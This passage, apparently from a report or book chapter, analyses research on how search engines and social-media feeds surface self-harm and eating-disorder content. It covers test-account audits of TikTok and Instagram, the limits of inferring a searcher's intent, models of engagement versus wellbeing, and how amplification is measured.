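The problem gets worse when few people type the query. Suppose an insider term from a community that encourages self-harm gets 50 searches a month, 30 of them from people who want the harmful item. If 80 percent of those 30 searches and 10 percent of the other 20 lead to a click on the item, its overall click rate is 52 percent. A supportive item with a click rate of 20 percent would be far behind. There may not even be a supportive item, since doctors and charities seldom use a community's private vocabulary. A search engine designed to return 20 results would then fill the page with whatever matches.

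In March 2023, Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues collected 37,647 results from five search engines for *One Click Away*, using 30 terms about self-injury, suicide and eating disorders. The terms included ordinary phrases and vocabulary from communities that promote these behaviours. The researchers judged that 22 percent of the results celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for such behaviour. Obscure terms produced the vast majority of these harmful results, and image searches produced half. The 22 percent figure can't be applied to ordinary searches, because the researchers chose many of the terms for their link to harmful communities and switched off the safety filter for web searches. Two people classified each result, but they agreed on only 69 percent, and others settled the rest.

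Specific queries can return more harmful results even when they are worded plainly. In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues compared general searches about suicide with searches about particular means. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, the share of harmful results was about 20 percentage points higher for the specific searches. On Google there was no clear difference, so specific queries do not always lead to more harmful results.

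People who search with insider terms differ from the average searcher, and a larger share of them may want harmful material. But people in recovery also use these terms, partly because platforms block the plain ones, so the term alone doesn't establish what a searcher wants. One British participant said that having to avoid plain words made people feel more isolated and ashamed. The mix of searchers can also change. If a newspaper explains a term to parents, many new searchers will be parents, but the stored clicks will still reflect the choices of the people who used it before.

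### The same words on different search engines

Borge and colleagues ran their searches in March 2021, so their results don't describe today's search engines. They used ten queries in English and Spanish, some taken from the searches of people who later went to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They ran each search in a private browser window so that the search engines had no user history to draw on. Of the first 20 results for each query, 22 percent on Bing, 19 percent on DuckDuckGo and 7 percent on Google encouraged suicide or discussed ways of doing it. Spanish queries produced fewer harmful results than English ones on Bing and DuckDuckGo, perhaps because there was less of this material in Spanish.

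Google had no better information about the searcher's purpose than Bing did, yet it returned about a third as many harmful results. A search engine can therefore reduce harm without working out why someone is searching.

*Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?* compares what the two return for the same query. Allen, who wrote it, used to work on cleaning up recommendations at Instagram and co-founded the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have done such jobs. In early 2024, after Instagram blocked searches for "bulimic", Allen searched for "bulimia" instead. Three of the first 15 posts broke a charity's guidelines on what is safe to show people with eating disorders. On Google, the top results came from hospitals, health services and a charity. To check whether hospitals just don't post on Instagram, Allen then used Google to search only Instagram. The results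 again came mostly from health organisations, so Instagram had good posts that its own search had not put near the top.

According to Allen, Instagram finds posts that contain the search term, predicts engagement with each, and subtracts a penalty for the chance that the post breaks a rule. Allen, who no longer worked there, offers one possible formula, the probability of engagement minus ten times the probability of a violation. In the thousand-search example, the harmful item would fall below the supportive one if a classifier gave it a 0.4 percent higher chance of breaking a rule. But if the harmful item is within the rules, an accurate classifier would not lower its score, and it would stay above the supportive one.

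Google ranks roughly by quality and relevance. One measure of quality is PageRank, which scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how high those pages score. Allen calculated a similar score for 20 million Instagram accounts. Almost none of the accounts in Instagram's results for "bulimia" had a measurable score, while many of the accounts that Google found did. To handle rare queries, Google can also use a map of topics, in which bulimia belongs to eating disorders and eating disorders to mental health. If it runs out of good pages about bulimia, it can show good pages about eating disorders instead of poor pages about bulimia.

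One former employee's judgment of one query is weak evidence about Instagram as a whole. Google's image search also did badly in Allen's test, because it showed pictures from responsible articles without the articles. But the comparison fits the Stanford results, because a page from a good hospital is a reasonable first result for the patient, the parent and the student. It suits the moderator less well, and it may disappoint someone who wants to hear from others with the same illness. A ranking that relied heavily on links could also place small accounts run by people in recovery too low to be seen, though one of the few well-linked accounts in Allen's results belonged to an influencer.

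### Searches that the platform suggests

In the cases so far, the searcher chose the words of the query. But autocomplete and suggested searches can supply the words, along with a purpose the person did not have when they started searching.

In the Stanford study, Bing suggested harmful further searches for the query "everything seems overwhelming and pointless", which mentions neither suicide nor a method. Of the about 34 suggestions Bing offered across the ten English queries, 44 percent pointed towards self-harm or harm to animals, and the rest pointed towards support. The supportive suggestions appeared for general queries such as "suicide", and the harmful ones mostly for specific queries about means. DuckDuckGo offered no suggestions.

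TikTok places suggested search queries on videos and above the comments. In *TikTok Search Recommendations*, Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues (2025) collected 259 of them from 110 videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers. TikTok tells creators that the suggestions draw on users' comments and on what other people search for after watching. On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on one influencer's videos concerned her relationships, although the videos did not mention a partner. Under two videos by a trans creator, TikTok suggested a search for her "as a boy". A word filter would not catch that query, because recognising the harm depends on knowing who she is.

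These suggestions have the same flaw as the average click rate, because a few viewers who gossip in the comments or search afterwards can determine what the app proposes to everyone else. Groups can also do this deliberately. During the 2024 Super Bowl, people posted the names of two Palestinian journalists under unrelated videos until TikTok suggested searches for them. Viewers cannot edit the suggestions or switch them off. They could report those above the comments but not those below the video. TikTok also counts "search value" when it pays some creators, which rewards videos that make people search.

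An account with no history can receive harmful suggestions too. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up seven TikTok accounts in Britain for invented 13-year-olds, using phones reset to factory settings, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, the investigators turned on the app's restricted mode and searched for nothing, yet saw sexualised search terms under "you may like". The terms led to sexual videos. TikTok said that it acted as soon as it learned of the problem. Since the investigators had typed no searches, the suggestions must have come from other people's behaviour, the few details in the profile or TikTok's own defaults.

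Campaigners and academics who tested Instagram's accounts for teenagers in the same year found similar failures. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), by the American child-safety group Fairplay, records that Meta, Instagram's owner, had said its strictest setting would make sensitive material harder to find in search. But autocomplete recommended search terms and accounts related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* and the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. Fairplay also reports that Instagram recommended ways round its own blocked searches, including "I want to hurt myself". An autocomplete system that learns from what people type could easily do this, because people who meet a block try another spelling. A list of failures doesn't show how often a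 teenager would meet one, but blocking a phrase achieves little if the search box then offers a substitute.

### Distress and help-seeking on TikTok

In their TikTok audit, Jamie and colleagues also tested whether the feed treats people who express distress differently from people who ask for help. They ran 30 accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, they searched for help on half the accounts and typed "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" on the other half. On every account, they watched the search results for 10 to 15 seconds each, then scrolled through 40 feed videos a day.

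Within each half, the accounts behaved in three ways. Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped the others after about seven. Avoidant accounts did the reverse. Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified videos as about mental health or not in real time, and later labelled videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful. The "harmful" label covered suicide and self-harm, misinformation, self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning cheerfulness that dismisses real illness. Self-diagnosis and toxic positivity were the largest groups, so most of the "harmful" videos were probably lawful, and many may have been within TikTok's rules.

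The table gives averages for the 8,727 videos.

| Behaviour | First searches | About mental health | Potentially harmful, all videos | Potentially harmful, feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% | 16.3% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
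| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

Viewing behaviour affected recommendations much more than the wording of the search. Accounts that kept watching mental-health videos got about four times as many as accounts that skipped them, whichever search terms they had started with. All the accounts began at similar levels. Levels dropped sharply on the second day for the avoidant and passive accounts and then stayed roughly steady, while levels for the engaged accounts rose for several days.

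The evidence is less clear on whether asking for help led to safer videos. Among engaged accounts, the figures for all videos show a third less harmful material after help searches than after distress searches, while the feed-only figures show no improvement. The two sets of figures can't both be right as the table defines them. Each account saw about 280 feed videos and 14 search results, so the feed was 95 percent of the total. If 42.9 percent of the feed had been harmful, at least 40 percent of all videos would have been, not 17.8. The figures for all videos fit the researchers' other finding, that help searches led to more supportive than harmful material and distress searches led to the opposite. If the figures for all videos are right, TikTok responded to the wording of searches but still put harmful videos in the feeds of accounts that had asked for help.

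The classifier's accuracy matters even more. The researchers checked it against one person's labels for 100 videos, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that were flagged correctly with the share of videos the classifier should have flagged and did. A perfect score is 100 percent. The classifier scored 77 percent for mental-health relevance, 65 percent for harmful videos and 64 percent for supportive ones. It found every relevant video, but only 63 percent of the videos it flagged as relevant actually were. In a sample of 100, this means it wrongly flagged at least 7 of at most 88 irrelevant videos, or at least about 8 percent.

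At that rate, a feed with no mental-health videos would still appear to contain 8 percent. False alarms could therefore account for much of the 11 to 13 percent measured for the avoidant accounts. The gap between these and the engaged accounts is far too wide for false alarms to explain, so the evidence that watching affects the feed is strong, but the evidence that two searches have a lasting effect is much weaker. The engaged accounts also watched whatever the model flagged, so its mistakes affected what they were shown as well as the count.

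A later audit found that searching for harmful content had no lasting effect on the feed. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. Each account scrolled, searched for terms linked to kinds of harm such as gambling, nudity and dangerous challenges, and scrolled again. The search results were 35 to 56 percent harmful, by a definition based on TikTok's guidelines. The share of harmful content in the feed after the searches was within a few percentage points of the share before them.

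The two audits don't necessarily conflict. In January the accounts watched 14 search results on one topic for at least ten seconds each. In the European audit, they paused for a second or less between scrolls and searched for many different things. A search may have little effect on the TikTok feed unless the person also watches the results. Saffari and Pierri's model also agreed only moderately with human judges, at 0.42 out of a possible 1, so it could have missed small changes in the feed.

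The European audit also tested accounts with a stated age of 13. Although TikTok had this information, 24 to 35 percent of their search results were of kinds that it restricts to adults, close to the share for the adult accounts. Either the search took little account of age, or too few other videos matched the terms. An earlier test, *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), also found little difference, with about 28 percent of search results harmful for both young and adult accounts.

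Searching doesn't always increase exposure to harmful videos. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), harmful videos made up 15 percent of what YouTube accounts with a listed age of 13 saw when they only scrolled, and 8 percent when they also searched. On TikTok, the share was 7.8 percent with or without searching.

### Could a platform infer purpose better?

The most obvious extra evidence of a person's purpose is what they searched for a minute earlier. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who searches a health site for "healing", then "acupuncture", then "chiropractor". Most people who search the site for a chiropractor want an appointment or have a question about costs, but this person seems to want general information about wellness.

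One study measured how often a query's usual intent matched the intent suggested by clicks in the same session. The two matched in 33 percent of cases on a health company's site and in 88 percent on Trip, a search engine for health information. How well a query reveals intent thus depends heavily on where someone types it. On the company's site, a model that predicted a session's intent from the query alone had an F1 score of 0.71. Adding earlier queries, earlier clicks and the page on which the person was searching raised the score to 0.78. On Trip, the same information raised it from 0.81 to 0.84.

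Session context therefore helps, but the "intents" in this work are tasks such as finding drug information or managing an account. The researchers inferred them from the type of document a person clicked, so a mistaken click counts as an intent. A father and his ill daughter might type the same three queries and open the same page, and even a system with a perfect score could not tell them apart.

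Instead of guessing, a platform could ask whether the person wants help, information or other people's experiences. The answer would give it a stated preference for that one search, and it need not keep it. But Borge and colleagues note that people who attempt suicide often work hard to hide their plans, and some of the British participants had learned to phrase searches indirectly to get past restrictions. Such people could easily give a false answer. A question may also put off someone who has only just found the courage to search, as a warning page might. Asking would probably be most useful where a wrong answer does little damage, such as in choosing between a helpline, a guide for parents and a recovery forum.

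Language models can recognise indirect wording that a list of keywords would miss, but they do best with plenty of text because the meaning of a phrase can depend on its context. Under the labelling instructions in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, "I hate living" doesn't count as suicidal thinking if it is clearly a reaction to circumstances, and a wish not to wake up counts only alongside other signs. A search query seldom includes this kind of context, and a better model can't recover information that the person never typed.

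When the text doesn't make a person's intent clear, someone has to decide which way the model should err. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a system in which one model is told to label any ambiguous text as suicidal. That is defensible if missing someone is the worse mistake, but it produces false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people who type a phrase are in immediate danger. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would correctly flag 18 people, miss two and wrongly flag 49.

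Clinicians can also underestimate or overestimate suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports a debate among clinicians about whether to assign risk levels at all. Someone labelled low-risk may be hiding thoughts they will soon act on, while someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in danger and may be harmed by the treatment that follows. Clinicians can at least ask a follow-up question. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cautions that tests of whether language models agree with clinicians about risk may not apply in settings without clinical supervision, and a search box is one such setting.

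The harm from a mistake depends on what the platform does next. If it moves a good medical page to the top of the results, the 49 people flagged by mistake are barely affected. If it locks their accounts or alerts their parents, the harm may be serious, and a teenager whose parents are part of the problem could be in more danger than before. A model's wrong guesses can sound as confident as its right ones, so a confident tone is not evidence that a guess is correct.

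Inferring intent also reduces privacy, even when the inference is correct. To use session context, a platform has to link searches that the person may consider separate. The conclusion that someone is suicidal or has an eating disorder is more sensitive than any of the queries behind it, and storing it creates a record that could leak or be used for advertising. A platform could reduce this risk by deleting the context after each session, which would also help the person who wanted an answer only once. But people who fear being watched may switch to another service, which is not always safer. Borge and colleagues included DuckDuckGo because its privacy might attract people thinking of hurting themselves, and nearly a fifth of its results were harmful.

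## What watching and clicking reveal about what a person wants

In the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, an account's viewing affected its feed far more than its searches did. Ranking by viewing time assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. The assumption is reasonable on its face, since someone who spends a minute watching a video could have spent it on something else. The platform can also measure viewing time without asking viewers what they want.

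Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a bowl of potato chips to question the assumption that people's behavior shows what they want. A guest at a party eats nearly all the chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. The host would probably be right to draw the same conclusion about a bowl of salad, but with chips, even a well-meaning host can make things worse by trusting what the guest does.

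Their mathematical model puts a platform in the host's position. The platform tries to make its users as well off as possible, without regard to advertising money, but it can observe only their behaviour.

### Two selves and one session

In the model, a person scrolls through a series of items, and two "selves" share the decision about when to stop. The considered self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The person could spend the time each item takes on something else worth *W*, so an item the considered self wants yields a net gain of *v* − *W*. The impulsive self reacts only to what is on the screen. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it, and the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

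A session then has two parts. The first lasts until the considered self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, the person gains nothing more but keeps going for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W* in lost time. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

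If the net value would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5. The considered self wants five items and gains 2 from each. Impulse adds one more item, which lowers the total value by 1, so the person watches six items for a net value of 9. The platform then tests two separate changes to the feed. One raises *p* to 0.8, and the other raises *q* to 0.875.

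| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items wanted | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 9 | 15 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, but one makes the person a third worse off and the other two thirds better off. A platform that measures only session length has no way to choose between them.

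Collecting more data on session length wouldn't help much. The length formula can be rewritten as 1/(1 − *q*) + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, and swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. The swap can still change the net value. With *v* at 3, a feed with *q* at 0.75 and *p* at 0.5 has a net value of 7, while a feed with the two probabilities swapped has a net value of 1, although sessions average five items in both cases.

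If the platform treats longer sessions as success, it may keep raising *p*. In the example, where *q* is 0.8, raising *p* to 0.9 lengthens sessions to 14 items and lowers the net value to 1. At a *p* of 10/11, sessions average 15 items and the net value is zero. If *p* goes any higher, the person stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net value of zero. They suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

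Moreish content isn't always bad in the model. If the average value of an item also rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* goes from 0 towards 1, the net value grows until *p* is about 0.55 and then declines. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. With *p* at zero, a tutorial that takes five short videos worth 3 each has a net value of 10, while one that spreads the lesson over ten videos worth 1.5 each gets twice the viewing but has a net value of 5.

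Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a nearly perfect guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. All these results follow from the model's assumptions, including that the considered self correctly predicts how a visit will go. The paper doesn't measure *p* on any real platform, so it shows how engagement can mislead but not how often it does.

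### What would tell the two feeds apart

The platform could ask people how many items they had wanted to watch. In the example, users of both feeds watch nine items, but users of the more moreish feed would say they had wanted five, and users of the other feed would say eight. The gap between the number wanted and the number watched measures *p*. Minimizing it would be a poor goal, though, because a person who never opens the app has no excess viewing either.

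A platform can also count the people who stay away, which requires no survey. Suppose someone has better things to do, so that *W* is 2. Their net value would be 3 on the original feed, −3 on the more moreish one and 6 on the one that holds interest for longer. The more moreish feed would therefore lose this user but lengthen the sessions of those who remain, so a company that averaged session length only over people who turned up would record a success.

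How people respond to changes in the app can also be informative. If many people leave as soon as a prompt suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Both inferences assume that the designer is right about how the prompt or the playback affects people, which the data alone can't establish.

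Satisfaction surveys after each session would allow a further test. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if *p* is larger than *q* and eventually rises if *q* is larger. Because survey answers are sparse, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to identify the content for which the platform can trust engagement, then relying on engagement for that content.

### Recovering from an eating disorder

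Content that holds the attention of someone recovering from an eating disorder may also harm them. Golbeck (2025), in *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse*, treats this as a problem for responsible recommendation. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a 2026 study of recovery videos on TikTok, points out that recovery is fragile and relapse is common. In August 2022 the British charity Beat surveyed 255 people who had experienced an eating disorder. One respondent, quoted in Beat's *Online Safety and Eating Disorders*, wrote that "there is a part of me that wants to see content" that will cause further harm, and called the algorithm "easy game for an eating disorder".

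*'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from 17 British women aged 18 to 25. One called the urge to look "morbid curiosity". Another said she knew that watching more would bring her more and still couldn't scroll past. A third had pressed "not interested" on such videos but had also clicked through to the accounts that posted them, and hated herself for it. Parnell and colleagues suggest that clicking through may have undone the effect of pressing the button. They also suspect that the button is least useful to people when they are most ill, since several of the women needed to be in a healthy frame of mind to use it. The women's beliefs about TikTok's ranking don't prove how it works, as the researchers acknowledge, but their accounts are good evidence of a conflict between what they watched and what they wanted.

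Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell, noticed the problem when she had an eating disorder and Instagram kept showing her exercise and food. In an interview with Rand and Hendrix (2025), in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, she argues that platforms don't intend the harm but can't distinguish obsession from enjoyment. An obsessed viewer may engage more than a contented one and give the system a stronger signal to continue. Firullo adds that each video may be acceptable by itself. A smoothie recipe or an abdominal workout breaks no rule, and the damage comes from seeing one such video after another.

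In the model, a feed that mixes two kinds of content behaves like their weighted average, which may explain why people stay on an app that does this to them. Suppose each recovery video is worth 4 to the considered self and has a *p* of 0.2, while each weight-loss video is worth nothing and has a *p* of 0.8. Let *q* be 0.8 and *W* be 1 for both.

| Feed | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|
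| Recovery videos only | 5.25 | 14.75 |
| Half recovery, half weight loss | 6 | 4 |
| Weight-loss videos only | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

The mixed feed removes almost three quarters of the benefit, but the person still benefits enough to come back. Sessions are also longer than with recovery videos alone, so a platform that compared the feeds by viewing time would choose the mixed one. The numbers are invented, but the situation resembles what people in recovery describe. Saukko, a social scientist at Loughborough University, found in interviews that people followed recovery accounts and blocked triggering ones, yet still saw diet and fitness posts, sometimes within minutes of a supportive one. In Beat's survey, 91 percent of respondents had come across harmful content, and 77 percent said that online spaces could be positive.

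The number of people who stay away may not reveal the problem, partly because of this mixture and partly because leaving is socially difficult. Parnell and colleagues note that young people may not see giving up TikTok as a real option when everyone they know uses it.

A video can also both help and harm the same person. For *Impact Ambivalence*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed 23 members of a South Korean online community for people with eating disorders. They deliberately didn't mention food videos or delivery apps, but 16 of the 23 raised the subject themselves. Some people watched others eat to control an urge to eat, but at other times the same sort of video set off a binge. Later interviews with 22 people showed a cycle in which people quit when they noticed the harm and returned when they expected the benefit. In a log, they would look like satisfied users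 when they returned. The model gives each feed one average value, which doesn't capture how a video's effect on the same person can vary.

According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, Scott Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Melbourne examined more than a million TikTok videos that the app delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group received over four times as many dieting videos (335 percent more) and about 44 times as many "toxic" eating-disorder videos (4,343 percent more), though the second ratio may partly reflect how few such videos the other group received. People whose feeds leaned more strongly towards this material had more severe symptoms. The illness may have shaped the feed through what people watched, or the feed may have worsened the illness, and this comparison can't separate the two. Saukko likewise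 says that her interviews don't show that exposure leads to relapse.

### The cost of steering a feed by behaving differently

People are often advised to train their feed by skipping what they don't want. Those who try often act on "folk theories" of how the system works, according to *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024). Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how burdensome such steering is even for someone who understands the system perfectly.

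One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract them and keep them listening longer. The person uses considered judgment to decide whether to engage with a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they engage. The system is designed for long engagement and has no direct information about what the person is trying to do. It infers this from which recommendations they accept and compares them with other users, many of whom do want the singer.

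To get calm music, the person has to refuse the singer, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Write *r*(*b*) for the reward from a calm song and *r*(*a*) for the smaller reward from one of the singer's. Refusing is worthwhile only if the person looks ahead over more than

*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

recommendations. If a calm song is worth 10 and the singer's is worth 8, the threshold is 10/2, or 5. If the singer's song is worth 9.5, the threshold is 20, because the person gives up 9.5 straight away to gain only half a point on each later song. Someone who looks less far ahead does best, by their own short-sighted reckoning, to accept whatever comes, and the system goes on recommending the singer. If enough other listeners share the person's aim and refuse the singer too, the system will offer calm music without this sacrifice. The burden therefore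 falls mainly on people whose wishes are unusual among those the system takes them for.

Shirali then adds a button that costs a little effort to press and gives no reward, so that pressing it shows that the person means it. Let *k* be the time a calm song holds the person divided by the time the singer's song does, and let *c* be the cost of the click. For a sufficiently small *c*, the threshold becomes

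(*r*(*b*) − *k* *r*(*a*) + *c*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

With rewards of 10 and 8 and a penalty of 0.5 for clicking, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.25 if the singer holds the person twice as long as calm music does, but only to 4.85 if the singer holds them ten times as long. In this model, the button therefore helps least when the temptation is strongest, which matches what the young women on TikTok reported.

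These theorems describe an idealised game in which people know exactly what they gain from each item and the system knows how people of each kind behave. These assumptions are probably too optimistic for someone with an eating disorder. In Shirali's model, the considered self always controls whether to engage, but several of the women interviewed said they had lost control of that decision. Skipping worked fairly well in the TikTok audit, but those accounts were run by software, which has no urge to look.

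### Recommendations that change what people want

Both models treat a person's wants as fixed. If recommendations can change those wants, a system can raise engagement by making people's tastes easier to satisfy, as well as by satisfying the tastes they already have. The incentive to change tastes is stronger when engineers train a system to maximise engagement over a long period, because the change takes time to increase engagement.

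In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to show how recommenders can shift users' preferences. The simulated users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to keep offering. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement, a second to maximise long-run engagement, and a third to maximise long-run engagement while also serving users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

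| Cumulative score | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with the added goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, judged by users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same choices, judged by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the highest engagement, but judged by its users' initial preferences, its recommendations were slightly worse than nothing. The added goals reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulated setting in which the incentive would show, and they acknowledge that real users and platforms may differ, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible. When they wrote, no one had measured how much real platforms shift people's tastes. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), some of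 them at Meta, apply the idea to harmful material in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, which is also theoretical and models how recommendations change people's inclination to consume such material.

Shifting preferences create a problem for the revealed-preference assumption that better measurement of behaviour can't fix. Even if viewing showed exactly what people wanted at each moment, the platform would be judging its recommendations by wants it had helped create. Judging them by the wants people had at the start is also flawed, because a person who joins TikTok while ill may hope to stop wanting certain videos, and a system that protected their initial tastes would also protect the illness. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps tastes fixed either, so they combine several standards.

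### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement data can reply that what people do is often a better guide than what they say. Someone may tell a survey that they want more documentaries because that sounds respectable, and then enjoy an evening of football clips. Engagement data also covers everyone who uses the app, while a survey covers only those who answer. On this view, a platform is paternalistic if it replaces what people choose with what it thinks they ought to choose, and few people would want a technology company to make that judgment for them.

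Much of this objection is right. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the considered self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. A tired parent who watches twenty minutes of comedy instead of going to bed as planned has not obviously been harmed, and the plan doesn't automatically deserve more respect than the enjoyment. But the conclusions Kleinberg and colleagues draw are more moderate than the objection suggests. They think a good host refills the salad without a second thought but does not ban chips. For most material on most evenings, behaviour is probably the best available evidence of what a person wants.

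The charge of paternalism is weaker in cases where behaviour is most clearly a poor guide to what a person wants. The woman who pressed "not interested" had told TikTok what she wanted. TikTok would have been following her instruction if it had acted on that, and a feed that gave more weight to her next click overrode it. Saukko, who doesn't regard social media as purely negative, also argues for giving people more control, according to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*. Her interviewees were already blocking, unfollowing and reporting things themselves.

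What people say they want can be as inconsistent as what they click on, however. One of the women interviewed by Parnell and colleagues described a "toxic part" of her brain that went looking for photographs of people when they were underweight. If asked on a day when she was looking, she might have said that she wanted to see them, and a week later that she did not. A platform that gives priority to the later answer favors one state of the same person over another. There is a good reason to do so in her case, because she said that she didn't want to look, but a platform rarely has such a statement from the person watching.

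## Measuring how much harmful exposure the recommender adds

The size of any amplification depends on the baseline. Suppose posts that glorify self-harm make up 6 percent of someone's ranked feed, 4 percent of the chronological feed from the accounts they follow, and 1 percent of everything posted on the platform that day. The amplification is 1.5 (6/4) relative to the chronological feed and 6 (6/1) relative to all posts, and a headline could correctly report either figure.

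The larger figure is the smaller one, 1.5, multiplied by 4, the ratio between the chronological feed and all posts. That ratio depends on whom the person follows and how often those accounts post, so 1.5 is the relevant figure for an engineer who wants to know what the ranking did. But platforms also recommend accounts to follow, so the recommender may be responsible for part of the 4 as well.

| Baseline | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
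|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | The effect of switching feeds | Past recommendations influenced whom the person follows |
| All posts on the platform | How far the feed departs from what people post | Nobody reads a random sample of a platform |
| The same feed with one part of the ranking changed | The effect of that part | Usually only the company can run the test |
| What the person would pick from the whole catalogue | Whether the system exceeds the person's own demand | Nobody can observe it directly |

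Two people who agree on the baseline can still report different numbers. If the share of harmful posts in a feed rises from 4 to 6 percent, one can report an increase of 50 percent and the other an increase of two percentage points. If the ranked feed also keeps the person scrolling for 150 posts instead of 100, the number of harmful posts they see goes from 4 to 9, which is 2.25 times as many. Comparing shares leaves out this extra scrolling, which engagement-based ranking is meant to produce.

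Some widely quoted figures have no baseline. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 186,727 videos from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and classed 6.11 percent as potentially harmful teen videos. More than half of those fell under child sexual exploitation imagery. The paper introduces the problem as algorithmic amplification, but 6.11 percent is only the share of such videos in the sample. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the recommender raised or lowered that share.

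### Test accounts and the labels behind them

A sock-puppet account is a test account that researchers run to see what a platform recommends to a given profile. Because researchers control the account, they can change its stated age, keep the viewing the same, and attribute any difference in the feed to the age. They learn how the platform treats accounts that behave like theirs, but it's often unclear how many people behave that way.

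In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a tool that learned by trial and error which actions on TikTok, such as liking or skipping, brought more videos on a chosen topic and in a chosen mood. It got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. A regulator could use such a tool to find out how easily someone can steer a feed towards harmful content. The result is only weak evidence of what ordinary viewers see, because the tool was designed to seek out those videos.

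Saffari and Pierri likewise describe the rates in their European TikTok audit as upper bounds on what the system can serve, not as estimates of what real users see. They also report how much the rates depend on labelling. They tried three ways of showing a video to the same language model. The model's agreement with human judges was 0.17 out of 1 with only the caption and transcript, 0.38 with the whole video, and 0.42 with eight still frames plus the text, so they used the stills for their main results. The model flagged more videos as harmful when it was given the whole video. For French accounts with a stated age of 16, the harmful share was 35 percent with whole videos and 28 percent with stills.

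Correcting for the model's known errors made an even bigger difference among the accounts with a stated age of 40. Italy had the highest measured rate, but after correction its rate was about 38 percent, below France's at about 49 percent. The model's provider also blocked it from judging about 1 percent of the videos. Where the researchers could tell the category, most were blocked for nudity or sexual content, so the count misses some of the most explicit material.

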